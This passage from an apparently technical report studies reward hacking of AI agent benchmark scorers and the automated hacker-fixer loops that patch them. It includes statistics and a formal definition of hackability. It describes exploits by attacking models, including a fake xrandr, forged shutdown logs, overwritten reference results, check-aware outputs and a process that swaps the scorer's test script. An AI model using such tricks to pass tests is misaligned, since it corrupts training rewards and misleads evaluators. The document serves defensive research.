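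A task that nobody can pass lowers the attack rate without making any usable scorer safer. Source-aware attacks succeeded at least once on 66 tasks without gates and on 73 with all gates. If the tasks without an honest pass were also impossible to attack, attackers would have beaten 66 of the remaining 75 tasks (88%) without gates and 73 of the remaining 100 (73%) with them. The real overlap between tasks without an honest pass and tasks that resisted attack is unknown, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a lower overall attack rate can hide weaker scorers on the tasks that honest work can pass.

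Removing the gates would also give an agent in training less reason to do the work rather than cheat. With all gates, an honest attempt is 28 percentage points more likely to pass than a source-aware attack. Without them, the difference is only 14 points. For blind attacks, the difference falls from 79 points to 64.

The apparent gain in security could easily be due to chance. The difference in source-aware attack success is 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 4 points if we treat the roughly 306 attempts per condition as independent. The 20-point loss in the honest solve rate is much too large to be explained by chance.

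Each gate's individual effect is harder to determine. Removing any one gate lowered the honest solve rate by at most 3.6 points, so the gates evidently catch many of the same bad patches. Removing the fresh solve left that rate unchanged but raised source-aware attack success by 10 points, which is odd because that gate exists to protect honest work. Each configuration has only one outcome, so these differences aren't a sound basis for deciding which gate to drop.

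Most of the drop in honest solves came early. The honest solve rate had fallen to 74.8% after two rounds of repair without gates, so even a developer who plans only one or two patches needs the gates.

### A file that eleven replays did not need

In the Terminal-Bench task pytorch-model-cli, the agent must write a command-line program that classifies images. An attacker found it could look up the answers by file name. The fixer added a check on the images' contents and narrowed the output list from the whole working directory to the expected files.

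All 11 known solutions passed the patched scorer. The fresh solver then wrote an honest program whose launcher depended on cli_tool.py. That file was not on the output list, so the launcher failed in the scoring container and the gate rejected the patch. The fixer added the file to the list and kept the new image check. All 11 known solutions then passed again, as did another fresh solve.

The gate worked, but the correction fits only the one solution that exposed the problem. An honest agent that put the same code in a file with a different name would presumably still fail. A more robust patch would accept any source file from the working directory except those that belong to the scorer. Alternatively, the instruction could state which files to submit.

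A single fresh solve is also a weak test. If a patch wrongly rejects one honest solution in ten, one solve will miss the problem 90% of the time, and it would take 22 solves to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one wrong rejection. Zhong and colleagues used a single fresh solve per patch in their earlier work on Terminal-Bench, and the honest solve rate fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, which asked the agent to debug a logistic regression, the fixer added a test that compared gradients with those of a reference. The test also rejected honest solutions that added regularisation, a standard technique that changes the gradients.

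Using all three gates doesn't guarantee that honest work will still pass. On SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solve rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5% after Zeng and colleagues' repairs.

### A compilation route that the reference solution never used

For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved time by checking each patch only against the reference solution. The task's instructions show agents how to compile custom GPU code with load_inline, a standard PyTorch function, but the reference solution never calls it. Some exploits examined the scorer's running code, so the fixer disabled the Python features those exploits used. The patch also blocked load_inline, which needs the same features. The reference solution still passed, so the loop accepted the patch.

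The researchers later gave the fixer one honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change to the scorer that would let that solution pass. The table shows the results for one task, which uses the same scorer as the other tasks in the set.

| Scorer | Blind attack success (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Honest solve rate (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Honest solve rate (Claude Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
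| Original | 76% | 98% | 90% |
| Round 5, as patched | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 61% | 98% | 92% |
| Final round, as patched | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final round, relaxed | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The final patched scorer stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. Relaxing it restored the honest solve rate and still stopped every attack. Relaxing the round 5 scorer in the same way raised attack success from 0% to 61%, apparently because its broad restriction had been blocking exploits that only the later patches fixed properly. Anyone who relaxes a scorer should therefore rerun the attacks afterwards.

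In round 11, the fixer noticed the problem without help by testing the scorer with its own load_inline solution, and it narrowed the block. Gemini's honest solve rate rose to 94%, but Claude's reached only 22%. Another patch ran every measurement in a new thread, which broke programs that set up their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library, as Claude's often did. An evaluator who had tested only Gemini's solutions would have thought the scorer was nearly fixed. Over the next two rounds, the fixer copied the broad block back in from other tasks, and both rates returned to zero.

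### Accepting or reverting a patch

These results suggest the following procedure, which combines the published gates with some additions.

1. Save the current scorer, and decide in advance how large a fall in the honest solve rate would be unacceptable.
2. Replay the hacked run, or its causal slice, on both scorers. The old one should award the score and the new one should refuse it for the intended reason, not because the replay crashed. Try a few variants of the exploit too.
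3. Compare the patch with the task's instruction. Every new requirement should follow from the instruction or from the need to isolate the scorer.
4. Replay honest solutions from several models, including every method that the instructions recommend. Read each one that fails, because it may be a hack that earlier checks missed.
5. Run several fresh solves with at least two models on both the old and the new scorer, and compare the rates. Requiring every attempt to pass would reject good patches, since capable models sometimes fail on their own.
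6. Attack the new scorer again, because the patch may have opened another route.
7. Accept the patch if the exploit fails and the honest solve rate stays within the limit. Otherwise, go back to the saved scorer and keep the failed solution as a test for the next patch. If the old scorer is too easy to exploit, suspend the task until a patch passes.
8. Give the accepted scorer a new version number and re-score the stored results of every model, not only those suspected of cheating.

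Re-scoring requires the files agents submitted, so evaluators should store these with the scores. Some old runs will lack a file that the new scorer needs. For example, an honest run on task 1219 may have left a working display but no startup script. The evaluator should repeat such a run or mark it as impossible to re-score, since counting it as a failure would penalise the agent for a requirement that didn't exist when it ran.

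The change in the total score isn't enough to judge a patch. Suppose 700 of 1,000 stored runs passed the old scorer and 640 pass the new one. That drop of 60 could come from 70 runs that now fail and 10 that now pass, and some of the 70 may be honest. Someone should read a sample from both groups before publishing the corrected scores.

Zhong and colleagues also compared successive versions of the KernelBench scorer by re-scoring the same set of attacks and honest solutions with each one. This comparison is fair when the agents never saw the scorer's code or received feedback from it, because changing the scorer could not have affected what they submitted. An attacker that can read the scorer's code would adapt to the patch, so the evaluator has to run that attacker again on each version.

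## Measuring whether successive patches converge

Patching has converged when the success rate of held-out attackers falls to a stated level and stays there when they search again for exploits, while the honest solve rate holds steady. A held-out attacker is one that took no part in producing the patches, usually a stronger or different model. Developers can easily mistake weaker results for convergence, because a patched scorer that stops only one exploit or one attacker looks much like a sound one.

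### Four claims about a patched scorer

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example for SETA task 1219 |
|---|---|---|
| The old exploit fails | Replays of the hacked run and its variants, which the scorer rejects for the intended reason | The scorer rejects the fake xrandr |
| The patching attacker finds nothing more | Failed attacks on the current version by the model whose exploits led to the patches | The model that built the fake xrandr finds no other way to pass |
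| A held-out attacker finds nothing within a budget | Failed attacks by another model, with its access, time limit and number of attempts stated | A stronger model that can read the scorer's code fails 59 times |
| No exploit exists | A proof that covers every possible submission | Nothing passes without a working display |

A replay of the fake xrandr can't reveal anything about the fake packages, so the old exploit's failure is only a minimum requirement.

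Automated repair loops usually stop when the attacker used during patching finds no more exploits. Zhong and colleagues give this attacker three attempts per round and label the task "robust against the current hacker" if all three fail. Their loop also applies this label if the fixer decides three times in a row that a supposed hack was legitimate, so the label doesn't always mean that attacks failed. Zeng and colleagues also stop after three failed attacks, but only if the loop has accepted at least one effective patch and no earlier attack on the current version has earned the reward. They describe the result as an empirical outcome, not a security guarantee.

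A scorer can be declared robust and still be exploitable. In one of Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench experiments, which used a blind attacker and no sharing of patches between tasks, the loop declared the scorer robust at round 2. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded in 61% of its blind attacks, the same rate as on the original scorer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate had fallen from 76% to 20%, so an evaluator who tested only Gemini would have seen a large improvement and missed that Claude's success rate hadn't changed.

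Zhong and colleagues argue that the patching attacker's failure is more informative when the scorer will face a model of the same generation, because similar models tend to find similar exploits. This is reasonable for a developer training one known model, but a training run may attempt a task thousands of times, and the patching attacker stopped after three.

Showing that no exploit exists takes a different kind of evidence. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares formal verification with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. A verifier that finishes without a counterexample has covered every input, which even a year of fuzzing does not do. But a proof covers only what it models. Böhme mentions a thief who took $31 million from the Ethereum platform in 2017 through a flaw in the implementation of a protocol that had a formal proof of soundness. To prove a scorer sound,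 a developer would also need a formal definition of the task, which few agent tasks have.

### When patching has to end

Suppose a scorer has N exploits, each patch closes at least one that is still open, and no patch opens a new one. Patching then ends after at most N patches. If the attacker always finds an exploit when one exists, none remain at the end. Otherwise, some that the attacker missed may remain.

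If submissions have a maximum length, the number of exploits is finite, but it is so large that the limit of N patches is useless. Counting mechanisms instead of submissions gives a smaller number, but a mechanism can return in another form. In SETA task 1301, the agent must repair a program so that it shuts down its worker processes properly. The attacker first forged the log entries that showed the workers shutting down. After a patch, it rewrote a worker that had to be forced to exit so that it would exit without force. It then started processes whose command lines matched those of the real workers, and finally generated replacement workers that imitated the tested behaviour.

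The first three patches each added checks on the workers. The fourth ran the submitted program under an account that couldn't change the original worker scripts. The patching attacker then failed three times, as did Claude Opus 5 with access to the scorer's code. Moving the trust boundary seems to have stopped the whole family of attacks, at least within those few attempts.

A patch may also fail to close the exploit that prompted it. Zeng and colleagues' validation gates don't replay the exploit, so a failed patch may go unnoticed until the next attack. Other exploits, such as the one in the secure-deletion task described earlier, can't be closed in the scorer at all.

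The assumption that patches open no new exploits is the least realistic, because most patches add code. On the Astropy task, an attacker disabled the NumPy function that the tests used to compare results. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, and the next attack overwrote it. The fixer then put the comparisons directly into the tests. In SETA task 778, an early attack fabricated a report on a system's devices. Repairs to tasks of this kind made the scorer run the submitted program or work out the expected answer independently. A later attack on task 778 had the submitted program call the scorer's own answer function.

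The sequence of patches was longer for KernelBench task 048, in which the agent must write a faster GPU program for averaging a large array of numbers. Zeng and colleagues first moved the scorer to a separate container and measured GPU time with an external profiler. Their loop then accepted five patches.

| Attack | Patch |
|---|---|
| Overwrite the saved reference results with zeros and return zeros | Accept only the solution file from the agent |
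| Read the saved reference results and return them | Run the submission before the reference program |
| Change the reference program | Run the submission under a restricted account and protect the reference |
| Return correct results when checked and zeros when timed | Check the result of every timed call |
| Compute the result once and reuse it for identical inputs | Use a new input for every timed call |

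The second patch may have made the third attack more useful. Once the submission ran first, it could change the reference program before that program produced any results.

After the fifth patch, the attacker used in the patching loop failed three times, and the loop marked the task as robust. Claude Opus 5 then found another exploit. The exploit ran the calculation on the CPU and gave the GPU only tiny operations, so the profiler, which didn't count CPU time, reported a large speedup. An ordinary clock, which Zhong and colleagues say KernelBench originally used, would have counted that time. The exploit therefore probably depended on the profiler, which Zeng and colleagues had introduced before the first patch.

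In a simple model, each patch closes one exploit and opens m new ones on average. If m is below 1, closing N exploits and all their successors takes an average of N/(1 − m) patches. Starting from 10 exploits, that is 20 patches if m is 0.5 and 100 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the expected number is infinite. When two patches both stop an exploit, developers should therefore prefer one that removes something the agent can influence, such as an unnecessary file on the output list, over one that adds another check.

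### Can a scorer be unhackable?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine when optimising a proxy can never make the true result worse. They use the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. The value J(π) of a policy π is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

Let J₁ be the value of a policy under the true reward and J₂ its value under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

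J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no pair of policies has this property, the two rewards are unhackable.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means a policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step.

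The result holds even if we consider only the policies within a fixed distance of the best proxy score, or only those that are nearly deterministic. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary by one of the researchers, adds the policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy. Keeping a trained model close to the original therefore doesn't by itself make a proxy unhackable.

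The paper illustrates the theorem with a cleaning robot. The true reward is one point for each of three rooms, but the proxy omits the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy never scores a worse plan higher, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. This changes if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns an expected 0.5 points on both measures. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the proxy scores the worse plan higher. Expected reward is linear in how often the agent does each thing, so two rewards with different weights will rank the options in some small trade-off differently.

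Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable, non-constant proxy whose ranking of the policies differs from the true reward's. But the proof only shows that such a proxy exists, and a developer's scorer may not be one. The later summary describes this exception as unlikely to help much in practice, because a tiny change to the true reward is enough to produce such a proxy.

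The theorem implies that a scorer which is merely close to the true reward is hackable on a set of policies like those above, however many patches it has received. A scorer that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does is unhackable, and this may be achievable for a task with a precise definition of success.

"Hackable" is also a broader term than "exploitable". A scorer that rejects one good solution and accepts a slightly worse one is hackable by this definition, even if the agents that produced them worked honestly. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it takes into account complicated behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to discover.

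The theorem concerns whether a bad pair of policies exists, so it leaves open how likely an attacker with limited skill and a limited budget is to find one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They suggest that future work could weight hackability by the probability of encountering the policies involved. The attack success rate is a rough measure of this kind for one attacker, because it is how often that attacker finds a hack.

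### What a run of failed attacks proves

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation. The last two columns give the chance that every attempt misses an exploit with the stated success rate.

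| Failed attempts | 95% upper bound | Misses a 1-in-5 exploit | Misses a 1-in-100 exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 51% | 97% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% | 90% |
| 49 | 5.9% | under 0.01% | 61% |
| 300 | 1.0% | under 0.01% | 5% |

Both repair loops stop after three failed attempts, and an exploit that works more than half the time could therefore still remain. The problem grows when each patch reveals another exploit. Suppose a scorer has five exploits that each work one time in five, and the attacker can find each one only after the previous one is patched. A loop that stops after three failed attempts would find all five only about 3% of the time.

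After 49 blind attempts missed the KernelBench exploit described earlier, the upper bound on its success rate is still 5.9%. About 300 failures would lower the bound to 1%, but even that may not be enough for training, because a long run would find and reward an exploit with a 1% success rate many times.

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks, and after patching it failed all three blind attempts on 201 of them. For any one of these tasks, three failures still leave an upper bound of 63% on the success rate. Pooling the 603 failures would give a bound of 0.5%, but this would be wrong because the 201 tasks were selected for having no successful attempts. If an evaluator chose 100 tasks in advance and all 300 attacks on them failed, a bound of 1% on their average success rate would be valid, though any single task could still be easy to exploit.

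The formula also assumes independent attempts. In the repair loops, later attempts within a round receive information about earlier failures, so the success rate can change from one attempt to the next. Even independent attempts share the model's blind spots, so a thousand failures by one model give an upper bound only on that model's success rate with that prompt.

An attempt should count towards n only if the agent attacked the scorer. An agent told to cheat may instead solve the task honestly, refuse or run out of time. Counting these attempts as failed attacks makes the bound too low. The evaluator should report them separately and run new attempts to replace them.

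If the judge misses some hacks, the bound on the hack rate will be too low. For example, if it recognises only 80% of successful hacks, a bound of 5.9% on the rate of confirmed hacks becomes about 7.4% for all hacks. This correction is unnecessary if no attack earned the reward.

### Estimating unseen classes of exploit

The variety of successful attacks helps show how much the search has missed. Böhme compares software testing with ecology, where researchers sample insects from a forest and estimate how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. For a scorer, each attack attempt corresponds to an insect, and each class of exploit corresponds to a species.

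The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next attempt reveals a new class of exploit as f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once in n attempts. Suppose 200 attacks on task 1219 produce 60 fake xrandr programs, 25 sets of fake packages, 9 fake processes, two other exploits that appear once each, and 104 failures. Then f₁ is 2, and the estimated probability is 2/200, or 1%. This doesn't give the number of unseen classes, which could be one that appears in 1% of attempts or a hundred that each appear in 0.01%.

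If no attack succeeds and the evaluator counts only exploits, the estimate is zero, which is falsely reassuring. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes using this kind of estimate as an upper bound in such cases. To do this for a scorer, the evaluator would also classify failed attacks by approach. If 12 approaches appeared only once in 300 failed attempts, the next attempt would have about a 4% chance of using a new approach, and an exploit that requires a new approach can't be more likely than that. The zero-success bound for 300 attempts is tighter, at 1%, but the 12 single appearances show that the attacker was still producing new ideas, so a longer search might be worthwhile.

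Böhme tested such estimates on six open-source programs, running a fuzzer for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates worked reasonably well even though the fuzzer chose inputs based on earlier results, and they became less biased as it generated more inputs. But the programs didn't change during the tests, whereas patches change a scorer while the evaluator is still counting exploits.

The estimate assumes that the next attempt comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A patch can break this assumption by removing one class of exploits, opening another, or leading the attacker to try different things. Patching also makes exploits look rarer than they are. On KernelBench task 048, each of the five exploits appears only once in the published account because the loop patched it after its first success. With one to three attempts per round and three failures at the end, combining all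 the rounds gives an estimate between 28% and 63%. This range reflects the patching schedule much more than the exploits that remained.

An evaluator should therefore make the estimate on one unchanged version of the scorer and start counting again after every patch. The evaluator should also define the classes beforehand, because finer divisions create more classes with a single member. For one comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each unchanged scorer before repairing it once. That design suits the estimate, but the result would describe the scorer only before the repair.

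### A test protocol

The following protocol combines the evaluation methods of Zeng and Zhong with additional safeguards.

1. **Fix the task set.** Choose the tasks before patching begins, and report any exclusions. A task that nobody can repair stays in the total.
2. **Define success.** Set the reward threshold, the judge and the classes of exploit in advance. Zhong and colleagues counted KernelBench attacks only from a twelvefold speedup, instead of tenfold, to leave out some arguably legitimate submissions. Such a choice is reasonable, but an evaluator who makes it after seeing the results can influence them.
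3. **Run regression tests.** Replay every known exploit and every known honest solution on each new version, because a later patch can undo an earlier one.
4. **Search again after every patch.** Let the patching attacker start afresh on the new version. Zhong and colleagues recommend showing it the scorer's code in the early rounds and hiding the code in the last ones, so that the final version also faces the kind of attacker they expect in practice.
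5. **Use held-out attackers.** Run blind, hinted and source-aware attacks with at least two models, and give them no history of the patching. Add newly discovered exploits to the hints, because old hints can become irrelevant as the scorer changes.
6. **Keep budgets equal.** Give each attacker the same number of attempts, time limit and tools on every version.
7. **Report both attack rates.** Give the rate per trial and the rate per task, which is the share of tasks with at least one success, separately for each attacker.
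8. **Measure the honest solve rate.** Use the same tasks and several models, and set the largest acceptable fall beforehand.
9. **Fix the stopping rule.** State the target rate, the number of attempts and the maximum number of patches before the first attack.

The attack rate per trial is the share of attempts that succeed, while the rate per task is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose an attacker makes three attempts on each of 100 tasks and succeeds 30 times. The rate per trial is 10%, but the rate per task is 30% if the successes fall on 30 different tasks and 10% if they all fall on the same ten. The rate per task also rises with the number of attempts. If every attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, an attacker defeats about 49% of tasks with three attempts each and about 89% with ten. If an earlier version faced ten attempts per task and a later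 one faced three, the rate per task could therefore fall even if the patches had no effect.

To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's success rate on one task is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 failures in a row, or 299 to show that it is below 1%. With three kinds of attack, two models and 100 tasks, 59 attempts each would require 35,400 attempts per version. Most evaluators will have to settle for an average over all tasks, perhaps with a deeper search on a random sample, and should say whether they measured the average or the rate on each task.

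A pass is weaker evidence that a patch works if the evaluator tests every version until one passes. Suppose an attacker's true success rate stays at 5% through ten ineffective patches. Each version has about a 5% chance of surviving 59 attacks by luck, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 39%. If a version must also survive 59 new attacks to be accepted, the chance of accepting at least one falls to about 2%.

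An attacker also stops being held out once its exploits guide a patch. If the fixer uses Claude Opus 5's CPU exploit to repair task 048 again, a later test needs a different model as the held-out attacker.

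## What repeated patching has achieved

Three projects have patched scorers over several rounds and attacked them again after each repair. Wang and colleagues extended BenchJack to repair benchmarks as well as attack them. Zhong and colleagues published a repair loop in June 2026, and Zeng and colleagues published a revised version in October. Attacks became less successful in all three projects, and the size of the drop depended mostly on whether the agent shared an environment with the scorer and whether the attacker could read the scorer's code.

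### The hacker-fixer loop

The June and October papers call their method a hacker-fixer loop. The hacker is a model that attacks the scorer, the fixer is a model that patches it, and the solver is a model that attempts the task honestly to check that the patched scorer still accepts good work. A round of the October version has these steps:

1. **Attack.** The hacker reads the scorer's code and has up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. If an attempt earns the reward, a judge decides whether it was a hack, so that the fixer doesn't patch the scorer against an honest solution.
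2. **Repair.** The fixer receives the evidence of the attack, the current scorer and several honest solutions. It can change the scorer, the agent's environment or the output list.
3. **Validate.** The patch has to pass the three gates described earlier. If it fails, the fixer learns why and tries again a limited number of times. If every try fails, the old scorer stays in place, and the fixer may get the same exploit again in the next round.
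4. **Attack again.** The hacker starts a new search on the patched scorer.
5. **Stop.** The loop ends when the hacker's attempts fail or after 15 rounds.

The models in the loop are deliberately weaker than those used to test the repaired scorers, because a developer has to prepare a scorer with today's models, but next year's models will try to exploit it. Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash in the loop and tested with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Zeng and colleagues used two smaller models in the loop, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and tested with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hacker in the loop has access to the scorer's code, which is meant to make up for its weakness.

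### Sharing patches between tasks

Zhong and colleagues' 100 KernelBench tasks all use the same scoring code. If each task had a separate loop, a hundred fixers would each have to discover that an agent can replace the timing function. The researchers therefore gave the fixers a shared repository called a defence pool. A fixer that writes a generally useful patch adds it to the pool, leaving out anything specific to its own task. If the pool contains new patches when another task's next round begins, the loop skips the attack and that task's fixer adapts the patches. The number of consecutive skips is limited, so that attacks on each task's own scorer resume.

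Over 14 rounds, fixers working on 45 tasks made 171 contributions to the pool. The final scorer for task 001, matrix multiplication, contained 15 of these, from 13 other tasks, and nothing written by its own fixer. Among other things, the borrowed patches ran the reference program and the submission in separate processes, made the random test inputs unpredictable, and rejected objects that postpone a calculation until the timer has stopped.

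Sharing can also spread a bad patch. After task 001's fixer had narrowed the block on load_inline, sharing brought the original block back. On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time with the pool and 24.0% without it, but its honest solve rate was also lower with the pool, at 64.8% compared with 72.6%. The pool may have stopped some attacks with patches that also reject honest work, though each difference is a little under two standard errors if the attempts are independent.

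For KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues had the loops share notes instead of code. Each note describes an exploit, the patch, what the patch assumes and any known harm to honest solutions. It also records whether the gates accepted the patch, so other fixers can learn from failures. The hacker reads the notes too, and can try an attack that worked on another task. If a fixer borrows a patch, the patch has to pass the gates again on that fixer's task.

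### BenchJack's patching rounds

In BenchJack's version of the loop, a coding agent patches the benchmark after each successful exploit, and BenchJack audits the patched benchmark again. Wang and colleagues first tried a single round. Almost every original exploit stopped working, but when they ran BenchJack again, it often found a new one. The patch reduced the share of hackable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit.

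Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. If the agent and the scorer run in the same environment, a patch may protect one file or program, but the agent can usually tamper with another. The researchers conclude that these flaws require a redesign, because patching the code doesn't restore the trust boundary.

The researchers continued with the four benchmarks on which the first patch had worked best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks on each were hackable, and none were on WebArena and OSWorld. The improvement is real, but the choice of benchmarks favoured the method. AgentBench also started with only 33% of its tasks hackable, although the paper's summary implies that all four benchmarks started near 100%. Good benchmark design doesn't fully explain the results, because the paper lists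 SWE-bench Pro's shared environment as a major flaw.

A bigger problem is that Claude Code both attacked and patched the benchmarks. A hack rate of zero means that Claude Code could no longer get past its own patches, but another model might have found exploits it missed. The patching results also include only hack rates, not honest solve rates, so a reader can't tell whether the patched benchmarks still accept good work.

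### The June loop against stronger attackers

Zhong and colleagues tested their patches with models that had no part in writing them. For KernelBench, they measured only task 001, since the tasks share a scorer. They collected 15 exploits from public reports and had Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt each one about nine times, for 133 hinted attacks in total. They also collected 49 blind attacks and repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.7. The rates below are for the scorers after the researchers relaxed them to accept honest work again.

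| Rounds of patching | Gemini, hinted | Gemini, blind | Claude, hinted | Claude, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 76% | 44% | 61% |
| 2 | 17% | 2% | 11% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 61% | 15% | 2% |
| 8, 11 and 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After two rounds of patching, Gemini's blind attacks almost never worked, but after five they worked nearly as often as on the original scorer. The success rate of Claude's blind attacks stayed at 2%. An evaluator who had stopped at round 2, or who had tested only Claude's blind attacks, would have missed the increase in Gemini's success rate.

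The final scorer stopped every attack by two models stronger than the hacker in the loop, but none of the attackers in the table could read the scorer's code. The hacker could, and it was still finding new exploits when the researchers ended the run after about 24 hours.

Terminal-Bench was harder to repair. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's hinted attacks fell from 50% to 39%, and the rate for its blind attacks from 39% to 17%. These figures count every attack attempt that passed, including some in which the agent solved the task honestly. After a judge excluded those attempts, patching still cut the blind rate from 31.5% to 12.7%.

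The hints for Terminal-Bench help explain why so many hinted attacks survived patching. The most successful attack leaves a background process running that replaces the scorer's test script when it appears. It worked in 87% of attempts before patching and 73% afterwards. The June loop left the agent and the scorer in the same container, and its fixer could only add checks inside that container, like BenchJack's fixer on SWE-bench Verified.

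### The October results

Zeng and colleagues separated each scorer from the agent before the first round. The table gives the attack success rate per trial for the original scorer, after separation alone (with external timing for KernelBench), and after the loop finished.

| Tasks | Attacker | Blind (%) | Hinted (%) | Source-aware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 88.2 → 3.9 → 2.3 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 |
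| | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 95.4 → 18.3 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 3.3 → 1.0 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 |
| KernelBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 88.7 → 0.0 → 0.0 | 95.6 → 96.9 → 62.9 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 3.1 → 0.0 | 67.9 → 3.8 → 0.0 | 98.1 → 92.5 → 81.1 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 → 1.3 → 1.9 | 27.7 → 0.6 → 0.6 | 64.2 → 74.2 → 44.0 |
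| SETA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0 → 46.9 → 20.2 | 93.1 → 3.0 → 1.9 | 80.6 → 86.5 → 66.2 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1 → 62.8 → 35.1 | 98.7 → 39.1 → 15.9 | 98.9 → 95.1 → 74.2 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 → 63.2 → 27.5 | 37.8 → 7.3 → 3.2 | 92.9 → 86.7 → 71.8 |

Separation accounted for most of the drop in successful hinted attacks. Most of the Terminal-Bench and SETA hints stop working once the scorer runs its own copies of the programs it needs. On those two collections, hinted attacks succeeded less often than blind ones after separation, probably because the hints led attackers to methods that no longer worked. The low success rates of hinted attacks are therefore weak evidence about exploits that suit the new design.

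Separation alone did little against source-aware attackers, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly on all three collections. Later rounds of patching produced nearly all of the improvement against these attackers, but source-aware success rates remained at 40% to 81%.

SETA's automatically generated tasks are the most worrying case for training. Between a fifth and a third of blind attacks on its scorers still worked after the loop finished.

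### Did the success rates converge?

Zeng and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 attack the Terminal-Bench scorers at several points during the repair. Round 0 is the separated scorer before any patches. The table adds the average fall per round since the previous measurement, in percentage points.

| Rounds | Source-aware success | Fall per round | Blind success | Fall per round | Honest solve rate |
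|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | | 30.1% | | 94.4% |
| 2 | 76.8% | 9.7 | 18.3% | 5.9 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 1.3 | 13.1% | 1.7 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 1.2 | 12.7% | 0.1 | 91.5% |
| 15 | 63.1% | 0.8 | 12.1% | 0.1 | 91.2% |

Nearly two thirds of source-aware attacks still worked after 15 rounds, and the success rate was still falling. The drop of 9.8 points between rounds 5 and 15 is about 2.6 standard errors if the 306 attempts at each point are independent, so it is probably real. Reaching 5% would take about 75 more rounds if the rate kept falling by 0.8 points per round, and more than 200 if each round instead removed the same proportion of the remaining successes.

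Even these estimates are optimistic, because the loop stops working on a task once its hacker has failed three times. Further rounds would not change that task's scorer, even if Opus 5 could still exploit it. The slowdown therefore partly reflects the limits of the loop's hacker, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a stronger hacker would probably help more than extra rounds. Cost need not rule out a stronger hacker, since Zeng and colleagues estimate that the full loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task in model use, excluding some judging and review calls.

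Blind success leveled off, changing by only one percentage point after round 5. The difference between rounds 10 and 15 is two attacks out of 306. Patching would have met a target of 15% for this attacker, but nobody had set a target in advance. A scorer that one in eight blind attacks can beat is also a poor source of rewards for training.

Attack success varied widely between tasks. After the last round, source-aware attacks succeeded at least once on 73 of the 102 tasks, and on those tasks about 88% of attempts worked. If every task had been equally easy to exploit, the overall success rate of 63% would have meant at least one success on about 97 tasks. The loop evidently made some tasks much harder to attack and barely affected others. A developer could attack the 29 unexploited tasks more than three times each, keep those where every attack still fails, and redesign or drop the rest.

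### One repair or many

An alternative to the loop is to collect many attacks on one version of the scorer and fix everything at once. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the same tasks, allowing 45 attempts to collect up to 15 successful attacks on each separated scorer. Claude Opus 5 was again both the attacker and the honest solver. The table compares the results. Its last two rows give results for the full loop with one part removed.

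| Repair | Honest solve rate | Blind | Hinted | Source-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| One repair, with gates | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without gates | 83.0% | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% |
| Two rounds of the loop | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| 15 rounds of the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
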